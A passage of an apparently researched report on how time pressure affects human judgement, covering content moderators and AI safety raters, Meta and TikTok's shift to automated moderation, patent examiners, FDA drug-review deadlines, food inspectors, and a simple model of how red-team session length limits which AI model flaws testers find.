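
The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected ambiguous proposals that they would have accepted before. With the dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common.

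Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback determines which effect occurs. When they cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, participants told after each answer whether they were right became less willing to say "blue", as in the low-prevalence effect, while those without feedback became more willing. Sensitivity hardly changed in either group. They propose that people without feedback notice how often they are saying "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

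Safety raters, who seldom get feedback, might therefore widen their idea of harm as harmful outputs become rare. But in a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, participants who had first worked with feedback did not widen the category at all after the feedback stopped. Raters who train with instant corrections on a queue with little harm could likewise avoid widening their idea of harm when they later work unsupervised.

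Raters with a wider idea of harm flag more borderline items, such as a sarcastic remark about a religion, but this does not make up for lost checking time. They will still pass a dangerous answer that looks safe, such as one that gives a wrong dose. A team could therefore flag more mild rudeness while missing just as many wrong doses, and its total number of flags would hide the problem. Neither study varied the time limit, so neither shows whether haste strengthens or weakens the effect.

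### Severity ratings

Severity is harder to study than detection because there is seldom a correct score. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 people in eight countries how large a fine various kinds of harmful post deserved, and how much Facebook should spend on removing them immediately. Participants could enter any amount. In every country, the amounts rose roughly exponentially from the mildest kinds of content to the worst, though countries disagreed about which kinds were mildest and which were worst.

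Averages on a five-point severity scale are hard to interpret when the steps represent unequal amounts of harm. Suppose each step triples the harm, so the five scores stand for 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units. A hurried rater who gives a 4 instead of a 5 understates the harm by 54 units, while one who gives a 1 instead of a 2 understates it by only 2. Both mistakes lower the average score equally. If haste mainly makes raters overlook the worst claim in an answer, the drop in the average score will understate how much harm they missed.

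Haste could also make scores too high. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues collected harm ratings and comments from 637 people on AI-generated images. One commenter pointed out that most viewers would mistake the paint in an image for blood. A rater who had two seconds to look might well score that image as gore, though ten seconds might be enough to see that it was harmless. The wording of the question also affected ratings, since participants consistently thought the images would harm other people more than themselves.

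Neither of these studies varied the time available, and the timed experiments on photographs, documents, headlines and luggage did not measure severity, so none of them shows whether a time limit makes people rate AI outputs as more or less severe. In theory, haste can raise or lower scores depending on the material, so a developer can't correct hurried ratings by adding the same amount to every score.

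The average severity of flagged items can also change because raters miss more items, even if they score each flagged item the same way. Suppose a queue contains 50 open threats, which raters score 5, and 50 veiled insults, which they score 2. Unhurried raters flag all the threats and 40 of the insults, for an average of 3.7. Hurried raters flag 48 threats and 20 insults, and the average rises to 4.1 because they miss more of the mild items. If the harder-to-spot items were wrong doses scored 5 and the obvious ones were insults scored 2, the same pattern of misses would lower the average from 3.3 to 2.9. To find out whether haste changes scores, researchers would have to compare ratings of the same items with and without a time limit, and count missed items separately.

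## Quotas and timers at work: content moderators and AI raters

Paid moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide whether a post breaks the rules, and some make thousands of these decisions in a shift, according to earlier research cited in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a slower pace of 600 to 800 items a day from Paul Barrett's 2020 report *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* Over eight hours, that is 36 to 48 seconds per item. Breaks and meetings may explain part of the difference, since a moderator who clears 800 items in six hours of reviewing has 27 seconds for each.

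At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about 120 words in 30 seconds. A full-length tweet of 280 characters takes about 12 seconds, so a moderator with 10 seconds can't quite finish it, let alone look at the conversation it belongs to. These paces are averages, so some posts can take longer.

### What an error rate counts

Employers usually set an accuracy target alongside the pace and have auditors recheck a sample of decisions. The score measures how often the moderator agrees with the auditor, who may be wrong. AI raters work under similar scores. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their answer down. The worker said managers often preferred not to handle appeals and advised people to raise their average by doing more good work. If a reviewer wrongly marks down one task in 20, the rater's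 score is 95%. Completing another 20 tasks without being marked down raises it to 97.5%, even if nobody corrects the reviewer's mistake. An accuracy target can therefore add to throughput pressure.

Small audits also make the scores unreliable. Suppose a firm rechecks 50 of a moderator's decisions each week and demands 98% accuracy, which allows one error. A moderator who is right 97% of the time would fail in nearly half of all weeks. If one item in 20 is harmful, the sample would contain only two or three harmful items, far too few to measure a hit rate.

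Platforms have disclosed little about how often their human moderators are wrong. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. Facebook judged what counted as wrong, and the figure combined wrongful removals with failures to remove violating content. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but has no matching requirement for human moderators. Platforms must also report how often they reverse a decision after a complaint, but this counts only mistakes that somebody contested.

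Leaked documents that Tonneau and colleagues cite suggest that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. This is compatible with Zuckerberg's figure that reviewers are right nearly nine times in ten, because his figure covers only posts that somebody reviewed, while the 5% is a share of all hateful posts, including those no moderator saw. Hurried judgement can explain only the misses on reviewed posts, although a platform may leave posts unreviewed because it employs too few people.

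Tonneau and colleagues measured Twitter's moderation errors from outside the company. For each of 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022, three native speakers of the tweet's language decided whether it was hateful under Twitter's own policy. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% included some that users had deleted themselves.

Of the tweets that all three annotators called hateful, 20% had disappeared, compared with 21% of those that only one annotator called hateful. Explicitly violent hate was also no more likely to disappear than other hate, although the numbers of hateful tweets were small enough that they could have hidden a moderate difference. Hurried moderators should find blatant cases easier to judge than doubtful ones, so probably nobody reviewed most of these tweets. A platform's overall removal rate is therefore poor evidence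 of how well its moderators judge the posts they see.

### Reviewing faster or reviewing less

The same researchers simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they have attracted, and moderators work down the list. The number of tweets that moderators can review in a day is

M × r × h / k,

where M is the number of moderators, r is how many tweets each reviews per hour, h is the length of the working day in hours, and k is how many people judge each tweet. Doubling the pace therefore halves the number of moderators a platform needs.

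The table shows what it would take to review the tweets that account for 80% of users' engagement with hate in eight languages. Tonneau and colleagues assume that moderators recognise all the hate they review, at any pace. The last column instead uses invented hit rates of 90% at 100 tweets an hour and 75% at 200. Where three people judge a tweet, the majority decides, and their errors are assumed to be independent.

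| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators | Cost as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue | Engagement with hate prevented, with invented hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 72% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% | 60% |
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% | 68% |

Under the researchers' assumption, the faster pace would save about $66 million a year with one reviewer per tweet and do no damage. With the invented hit rates, one slower reviewer prevents more engagement with hate than three faster ones and costs about two-thirds as much. If the three faster reviewers all missed the same tweets, they would do no better than one of them.

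The slowest and most expensive arrangement may still be affordable. For English tweets alone, it would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, while the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10%. The estimate covers wages for reviewing hate speech, but not management, training, software or the review of other harmful content.

A platform that can't hire more moderators has a better reason to hurry the ones it has, because it misses every harmful post that nobody reviews. At the staffing levels Twitter reported, the simulated moderators prevented about a quarter of engagement with hate. Suppose doubling their pace raised the share they reviewed from 25% to 40%, while their hit rate fell from 90% to 75%. They would then prevent 30% of engagement with hate instead of 22.5%. But a platform whose moderators already reviewed 80% would gain much less coverage by hurrying them. If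 the share they reviewed rose only to 90%, with the same drop in hit rate, they would prevent 67.5% of engagement with hate instead of 72%.

The result can differ for subtle hate, even at a platform that reviews very little. If the platform raised the share it reviews from 25% to 40% and moderators' hit rate on coded insults fell from 80% to 40%, it would prevent 16% of engagement with those insults, down from 20%. It would remove more hate in total but fewer coded insults, and a manager who counted total removals would see only the increase.

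This argument for hurrying applies less well to AI raters. When a rater doesn't get to a chatbot answer, the developer loses one label from a sample, and a smaller sample of careful labels may be more useful than a larger one in which raters tend to miss the same problems.

### Meta and TikTok replace moderators with software

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems for moderation and rely less on outside contractors. The contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The 90% in that title seems to refer to work rather than staff. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the Financial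 Times, describes a plan for language models to take over more than 90% of human reviews for some types of content by the end of the year.

TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and some were still fighting their dismissal in November 2026. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and credits automated detection with over 97% of those removals. That percentage leaves out every harmful video TikTok failed to remove and doesn't distinguish rightful removals from mistakes, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The remaining 3% of removals would still amount to as many as 60,000 videos a day.

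In Meta's early tests, its new automated systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its human review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also describes a hijacked account that the software detected from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, none of which would look suspicious to a reviewer on its own. People working quickly are likely to miss this kind of harm because the evidence is spread across several places. Software can check all of them every time, so automation might prevent some of the misses caused by haste.

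*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a later statement with more modest overall figures, in which the company's new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more actual violations. Both figures are relative, and Meta gave no baseline. The 10% increase could mean that the systems find 55% of all violations where reviewers find 50%, or 99% where reviewers find 90%.

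Meta's March announcement compares the software with "our review teams", which suggests people working at their usual pace. In the headline experiment by Sultan and colleagues, participants without the six-second limit made about 10% fewer errors than those with it. Judging headlines is a different task, but a similar gain from extra time would close most of a 13% gap. Comparing the software with moderators at their present speed is fair for deciding whether to replace them, but it can't show that the software is more accurate than people who have time to think.

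The result also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake, which Meta did not specify in its statement. The Decoder reports that the models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers regularly passed veiled threats because they had no time to look up the context, a model trained on their decisions would probably pass them too, and an auditor working just as fast would mark the model correct.

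Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems handled nuance badly, especially in languages other than English, and often removed harmless posts. One argued that nuanced decisions required human reviewers. Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that users can appeal.

The employees' complaints and Meta's figures could both be accurate. Suppose that out of 1,000 posts, 900 are straightforward and 100 need nuanced judgment. Human reviewers make 50 mistakes on the first group and 20 on the second, while the software makes 31 and 30. The software makes 13% fewer mistakes overall (61 instead of 70) but 50% more on the posts that need nuanced judgment. Meta would have to publish separate error rates by language and type of content to settle the matter.

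Outside counts are also inconclusive. The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But more people may have heard of the group and reported their cases to it, and the count does not show which takedowns were wrong.

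The employees also described "skeleton teams", but reports of the interviews differ on their size. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* says that layoffs cut some teams by half or two-thirds.

Moderators who remain may face more throughput pressure even if their quota stays the same. Suppose that 80 of every 100 posts are easy and take 20 seconds each, while the other 20 are hard and take 90. The average is 34 seconds. If software then takes over nine-tenths of the easy posts, moderators are left with 8 easy posts and 20 hard ones, and the average rises to 70 seconds. A quota based on the old average would allow less than half the time needed. In its announcement, Meta says that people will continue to make the most complex and important decisions, such as on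 appeals against disabled accounts, but it does not say how much time they will have.

### Timers for AI raters

AI raters usually have minutes rather than seconds per task, because they have more to read and check. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that timers for raters of Google's AI had dropped from 30 minutes per task to 15, and WIRED reported timers of five minutes. If reading an answer takes two minutes, the drop from 30 minutes to 15 would cut checking time from 28 minutes to 13. Neither report measured the effect on accuracy.

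Clients and contractors often agree on the time per task before the work begins. In *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, Chandhiramowuli describes how AI companies push for a shorter average handling time, while annotation firms resist but don't want to upset their clients. A senior manager in India told her that six seconds was the industry standard for drawing a box around an object in an image. A fixed time may work fairly well for drawing boxes, but it works much less well for fact-checking, because one answer may contain nothing to look up and the next may contain a dozen doubtful claims.

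Competition for contracts adds to the pressure. A worker for Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a meeting held before the company had won the project, where the person in charge warned raters, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". Another Digitive worker said that raters under pressure couldn't tell whether they were ahead of or behind their colleagues. A worker in that position has reason to keep speeding up even after meeting the published time.

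Of the surveyed workers whose jobs had estimated task times, more than half felt the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else for this reason, and 33% did so frequently every week.

Skipping a difficult answer can bias the labels if the answer then goes to another rater instead of a specialist. Suppose a long answer contains a wrong dose that half of all raters would suspect and the other half would miss. Those who suspect it can't check it in five minutes, so they skip the task, and the answer passes to other raters until one misses the error and marks it safe. With enough time to check, half of the raters would have flagged it. Every rater has behaved reasonably, and a log of submitted labels would show no disagreement.

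Raters employed by Google's contractors used to skip answers that required expertise they lacked. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This gets more answers rated, but a rater who can judge an answer's tone and grammar may not be able to tell whether its medical advice is dangerous.

Inadequate training makes the time limits harder to meet. Only 13% of surveyed workers said they never had to do tasks without adequate training, and only 15% called their training highly effective. Raters who have to work out what the instructions mean have less time to judge the answer. A fact-checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that raters would still make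 some of the same errors if they had more time.

A timer can push raters towards false alarms instead of missed harm. A former Outlier worker described tasks that required them to make an AI system misbehave within two hours and paid nothing if they didn't succeed. A tester with ten minutes left would have a strong incentive to report a doubtful failure as a real one. The developer could therefore end up with false alarms, whereas a moderation firm that punishes wrongful removals ends up with missed harm.

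### Who answered the survey

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks, so the response rate is unknown. The introduction to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* listed supporting organisations "working to build worker power" as one aim, which probably attracted people unhappy with their jobs.

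The result on time estimates also comes from a small sample. About 110 of the 160 workers had such estimates, so "more than half" means at least 56 people, spread across many employers and kinds of work. Some also had a financial interest in the answer, because their pay depended on the estimate and a longer one would mean more money for the same task. Their complaint may still be right, and employers have the opposite interest.

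Spence and DeMarco's research gives a rough idea of how much voluntary surveys can exaggerate problems. They also surveyed 160 people, but these were content moderators at a company that employed about 200, a response rate of 80%. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 35% in an earlier survey open to anyone online. Low wellbeing was about equally common in both, at 29% and 27%. The two groups differed in age and region, so recruitment may not explain the difference in distress. If self-selection had inflated the complaints about time estimates by about the same ten points, over 40% of the workers concerned would still have found the estimates too short.

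Fear of retaliation may have kept other critics from answering the survey. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a labour complaint alleging that GlobalLogic, one of Google's contractors, had illegally silenced workers who discussed their pay. One of the workers said the company had introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated an earlier union survey. Even if the later survey's participants were more dissatisfied than the average rater, they may not have included some of those with the worst experiences.

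The testimony is strongest on what the rules are. Workers at different companies independently describe expiring tasks, unpaid overruns and close monitoring, and Chandhiramowuli heard about similar targets from management in India. The testimony is weaker on how common these rules are among AI raters as a whole, and weakest on accuracy, because workers can report that they rushed but often don't know which answers they got wrong. A rater who missed a dangerous dose, for example, has no reason to remember the task. Raters may also blame the timer for errors caused by poor instructions or a lack of expertise.

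The companies have better evidence. Telus workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the rating software records the time spent on each task and that their employer scores them every week on quality-control tasks. A company that halves a timer can compare those scores from before and after the change, if the quality-control tasks include subtle harm and stay equally difficult.

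## Patent examiners, drug reviewers and food inspectors with less time

Outsiders rarely see how raters' scores change when a company shortens its timers. Researchers know more about professions that have had natural experiments, in which a rule changes the time allowed per case for reasons unrelated to the case itself. When a rule cuts the time for easy and hard cases by the same share, difficulty can't explain a rise in errors, whereas it could in an ordinary work log.

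### Patent examiners who lose hours when promoted

The US Patent Office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application by the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion reduces the hours by about 10 to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14, while one who handles simple tools gets 19.7 and 10.2 at the same grades. The hours work as a quota, and the office checks examiners' output every two weeks. Supervisors hand out applications within each technical group more or less at random, so promoted examiners don't receive better inventions.

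In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman used records of more than a million applications to follow about 9,000 examiners through their promotions. The table shows how examiners' work changed between grade 7 and grade 14.

| | Average across grades | Change from grade 7 to grade 14 | Change allowing for years of experience |
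|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Share of rejections that were for obviousness | 45% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited earlier documents that the examiner supplied | 55% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| US patents that Europe and Japan both allowed as well | 44% | – | −7.0 points |

The second row comes closest to comparing subtle with blatant harm. An examiner can reject an invention as not new by finding one earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, the examiner usually has to combine several documents and explain why a skilled person would have put them together. Frakes and Wasserman expected hurried examiners to cut back on obviousness rejections first. The share of those rejections fell as examiners rose through the grades, while rejections on other grounds levelled off. However, the records show only whether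 an application received at least one rejection of each kind, not how thorough those rejections were.

The third row is a rough measure of how hard examiners searched. It covers only applications that ended in a patent, and the change shrinks to two points after adjusting for experience.

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether promoted examiners granted more patents simply because they had become better at recognising good inventions, in which case the extra grants would do no harm. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application and apply similar standards. Inventions approved by grade-14 examiners won patents in both places less often.

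A rough calculation suggests that few of the extra patents deserved to be granted. Suppose an examiner's grant rate rises from 60% to 70%, and the share of those patents that both foreign offices also allow falls from 48% to 41%. Out of 100 applications, all three offices allow about 29 in both cases, so almost none of the ten extra patents would have passed both foreign offices. The true share is probably higher, or at least very uncertain, because inventors who apply abroad aren't typical. Failure abroad also doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid, since more than half of the patents in this comparison failed in at least one foreign office.

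Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, so the extra grants might have another cause. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while the examiner stayed in the same grade, by more than five percentage points over nine years at grade 14. Pay rises within a grade, which leave the hours unchanged, did not prevent this decline. If examiners had simply grown lax over the years, the rates should have risen between promotions. Only the last two promotion steps let examiners sign decisions alone, and grants rose at the earlier steps too. Supervisors may still have informally relaxed their oversight before examiners gained that authority.

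### Why hurried examiners approve

Patent law pushes hurried examiners toward wrongful grants rather than wrongful rejections, because it presumes that an application is valid unless the examiner finds and explains a reason to reject it. An examiner who runs out of time without such a reason must grant the patent. Granting also requires almost no written justification, whereas even a weak rejection requires some.

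A hypothetical patent examiner receives 100 applications, 40 of which should be rejected. In each half of the allotted time, the examiner finds grounds to reject half of the bad applications not yet caught. With the full time, the examiner rejects 30 and grants 70, ten of them by mistake. With half the time, the examiner rejects only 20 and grants 80, 20 of them by mistake. All ten additional errors are wrongful grants, although the examiner applies the same standards.

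Haste can lead patent examiners to reject applications as well as approve them. In *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, Wasserman describes examiners who write quick, poor rejections in the early rounds of a review to meet a deadline. Examiners earn credit towards their quota for the first decision letter as well as for the final outcome, so a weak rejection can count as much as a good one. The weak rejection then leads to another round of review when the applicant replies. Wasserman estimates that doubling examiners' time would save 0.56 rounds per application.

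Time pressure pushes patent examiners towards the step that takes the least work and still counts as output. In the first letter to the applicant, that can be a poor rejection, and in the final decision it is usually a grant.

### Hard and easy judgements about drug patents

Drug companies usually patent a new drug's active ingredient first. Later they apply for secondary patents on features such as a slow-release version or a different way of taking the drug. Active ingredients are easier to assess, because a chemical structure defines the invention exactly and the Patent Office has good tools for searching structures. Deciding whether a slow-release tablet was an obvious step takes a wider search and more discretion.

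Frakes and Wasserman (2023), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, conclude that the time examiners now have leads them to issue poor secondary patents. In a 2022 version of the paper, they report that the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points after the examiner was promoted. They found no such drop for patents on active ingredients. The drop was larger when the examiner could not have seen the European office's own search report, as one would expect if examiners lacked the time to do the search themselves.

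The comparison between hard and easy patents rests on a fairly small sample. A 2020 version of the paper used 2,678 secondary patents but only 624 on active ingredients, and Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that the difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The drop also lasted only about six months, and within a year of the promotion the European office was allowing as many of the examiner's secondary patents as before. Examiners may have learned to work within the shorter hours. Frakes and Wasserman also raise the possibility that examiners slackened for a while to celebrate.

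In February 2010 the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the results make the celebration theory less likely. According to the 2020 version, the share of secondary patents that the European office allowed was 9 percentage points higher for those issued in the following two years than for those issued in the two years before. Patents on active ingredients again showed no clear change. Every examiner received the extra time at once, so there is no control group, and something else may have improved in the same period.

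These mistakes are expensive because a wrongly granted patent can keep cheaper generic drugs off the market. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for one year's reviews of secondary patents would bring generic competition forward by 16.9 years, added up across many drugs.

More time may not be enough on its own. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) reports that examiners cut and paste rejections, producing nearly identical records for different applications. It also reports little difference, at the examination stage, between drug patents that later survived a court challenge and those that did not. Examiners who reuse rejections this way would not necessarily spend two more hours looking for other grounds to reject an application.

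### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return promised to decide on most new drugs by a deadline. The deadline was initially 12 months and later 10 for standard drugs, and six months for priority drugs, which appear to offer a significant advance.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports the original rates and the FDA's objection that its own database showed different approval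 times. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drug evaluation, said in response that the deadlines were guidelines and that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter then published corrected figures. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had also missed many.

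| Severe safety problems | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| As published in March 2008 | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
| As corrected in July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduced the ratio between the groups from more than four to about three. The corrected percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few changes to the data can noticeably alter the result.

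In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines had changed the timing of approvals. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. There was no similar peak before the deadlines existed, and when the standard deadline moved from 12 months to 10, the peak moved with it.

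Among 337 drugs, approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a later new black-box warning by 3.3 and the odds of a later safety withdrawal by 6.9. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is very uncertain, and its standard error is compatible with anything from about 1.5 to more than 30. Safety alerts were also more common for drugs approved in those two months.

This evidence is weaker than the patent evidence because nobody assigned drugs to the deadline at random. A drug with worrying trial results may reach the deadline because it takes longer to review, and may later prove dangerous however much time the reviewers have. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching similar drugs. They also compared near-deadline approvals with drugs that had spent about as long under review before the deadlines existed, which is a better test because drugs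 that are merely slow to review should appear in both groups. The link remained, but *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, describes it only as a potential link.

Drug law, unlike patent law, also has no default of approval. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective, so reviewers can meet a deadline by sending the application back. The study covers only approved drugs, so it cannot show whether the deadlines also caused wrongful refusals.

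Some of the damage may have come after reviewers had made the main decision. They finish writing a drug's label at the end of the review, and in a 2003 government survey FDA staff complained of having to rush this step. If a drug later needs a black-box warning, reviewers may have been right to approve it but too mild about its dangers, which in a rater's work would be an error of severity rather than a miss. (Some dangers, of course, only emerge once many people have taken a drug.)

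### Inspectors at the end of a shift

Food inspectors usually have to finish several visits in a day. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed thousands of American food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each successive visit of the day, or roughly 12% fewer on the fifth visit than on the first. They also cited about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to keep them past the usual end of their shift. Tiredness could explain the decline over the day, as it might among annotators, but the end-of-shift effect looks more like the result of inspectors wanting to get home.

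Inspectors also cited about 1.5% more violations at an establishment for each additional violation they had cited at the previous one. At that rate, an inspector who had just recorded ten violations instead of two would cite about 13% more in the next kitchen, even if it was no dirtier. If raters behave the same way, they are more likely to flag a borderline answer after a run of harmful items than after a run of harmless ones.

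Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) found a much larger effect in a pilot experiment, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*. When radiologists read CT scans at about twice their normal speed, the rate of major misses rose from 10% to about 27%. Only five radiologists took part, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. But the result suggests that specialist training doesn't protect people against errors when they have to work at double speed.

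### How far AI safety review resembles this work

Many safety tasks also favor approval by default, though because of habit and software rather than law. A rater who finds nothing wrong passes the item, and a red team that finds no flaw has nothing to report. If flagging requires a category and a written reason, the rater, much like a patent examiner, has to do more work to reject than to approve. The default can also favor flagging, as it did for the Outlier workers who earned nothing unless they made a model misbehave. To predict whether hurried evaluators will wrongly pass or wrongly flag items, a developer can check what happens to an item when the evaluator runs out of time and has nothing to report.

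Managers in all these settings can count finished work more easily than they can judge its quality, which is the multitask problem again. Frakes and Wasserman point out that a backlog of patent applications is more visible than the quality of examination. Carpenter and colleagues make a similar point about the FDA, where everyone notices a missed deadline at once but the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear.

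Missed harm is probably even harder to see in AI work. The researchers could count court challenges to bad patents and doctors' reports of drug injuries. But a wrong label on a chatbot answer is one of thousands of labels in a training set. If the model later recommends a dangerous dose, nobody is likely to trace the advice back to a rushed rater.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to safety evaluation. A patent examiner who loses half of 45 hours still has almost three working days for the application, whereas a rater who loses half of five minutes may have time only to read the answer. Some raters also lack the expertise that lets examiners and drug reviewers make use of extra time. But several raters often judge the same item, so one may catch what another missed, while a senior patent examiner can sign a decision alone.

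Harmful outputs are also much rarer than bad patent applications. About a third of applications fail, so a large increase in wrongful grants noticeably raises the overall grant rate. In the earlier example, halving the examiner's time cut the share of bad applications caught from 75% to 50% and raised the grant rate by ten points. If the share of harmful items a rater caught fell by the same amount in a queue of 1,000 items, 30 of them harmful, correct flags would drop from about 23 to 15. The pass rate would rise by less than one percentage point, and a manager could easily conclude that the model had become safer.

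## Red teaming under a time budget

Time pressure limits which flaws a red teamer finds, as well as how carefully they judge them. Unlike a patent examiner, who decides on an application somebody else has written, a red teamer starts with only a model and has to invent ways to make it misbehave before the deadline.

A simple model of this search gives each flaw a discovery rate λ, which is how often per hour a tester would come across it. If the rate stays constant, the chance of finding the flaw within t hours is

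1 − exp(−λt),

and finding it takes 1/λ hours on average. Plotting this chance against time gives the flaw's discovery curve, which climbs quickly at first and then levels off.

| Discovery rate per hour | Average time to find | Chance within 30 minutes | Chance within 2 hours | Chance within 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 1 hour | 39% | 86% | almost 100% |
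| 0.2 | 5 hours | 10% | 33% | 86% |
| 0.02 | 50 hours | 1% | 4% | 18% |

Suppose a model has ten easy flaws, each with a rate of 6 per hour, and 40 obscure ones, each with a rate of 0.2 per hour, and the testers look for all of them at once. After 30 minutes they can expect to have found about 13 flaws, of which nine or ten are easy. After ten hours they can expect to have found about 45, of which 35 are obscure. Anyone who saw only the 30-minute list would think the model's flaws were mostly easy to find.

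Whether shortening a session reduces detection of obscure flaws or easy ones more depends on the session's original length. Going from ten hours to five lowers the chance of finding each obscure flaw from 86% to 63% and leaves the chance for easy ones unchanged. But going from 30 minutes to 15 lowers the chance for each easy flaw from 95% to 78%, and for each obscure one only from 10% to 5%, because testers would miss most obscure flaws even with the full 30 minutes. Halving a session has the largest effect on flaws that testers had a 75% chance of finding in the full time, lowering that chance to 50%.

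A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety unless it was long. If a flaw takes five hours to find on average, a team has to search for three times as long, about 15 hours, before its chance of missing the flaw drops to 5%. The same ratio applies to any flaw, so a 30-minute session that finds nothing is good evidence only against flaws that take an average of ten minutes or less to find.

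### Many testers or much time

In this model, only the total hours matter, so twenty people with 30 minutes each have the same 86% chance of finding an obscure flaw as one person with ten hours. But people have to learn how the tool works and how the AI model responds before they can search effectively. If that takes each of them 20 minutes, the twenty people search for a total of only three hours and 20 minutes, and their chance falls to 49%. The person working alone also loses 20 minutes, but this lowers the chance by only about one percentage point.

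A crowd has a different advantage, since a flaw that one person finds easily may never occur to another. Suppose half of all people would find a certain flaw at a rate of 0.4 per hour and the other half would never find it. One person with ten hours has a 49% chance of finding it, because that person may be from the half who never would. Twenty people with 30 minutes each have an 85% chance. If each of them loses 20 minutes to orientation, their chance drops to 48%, about the same as the one person's.

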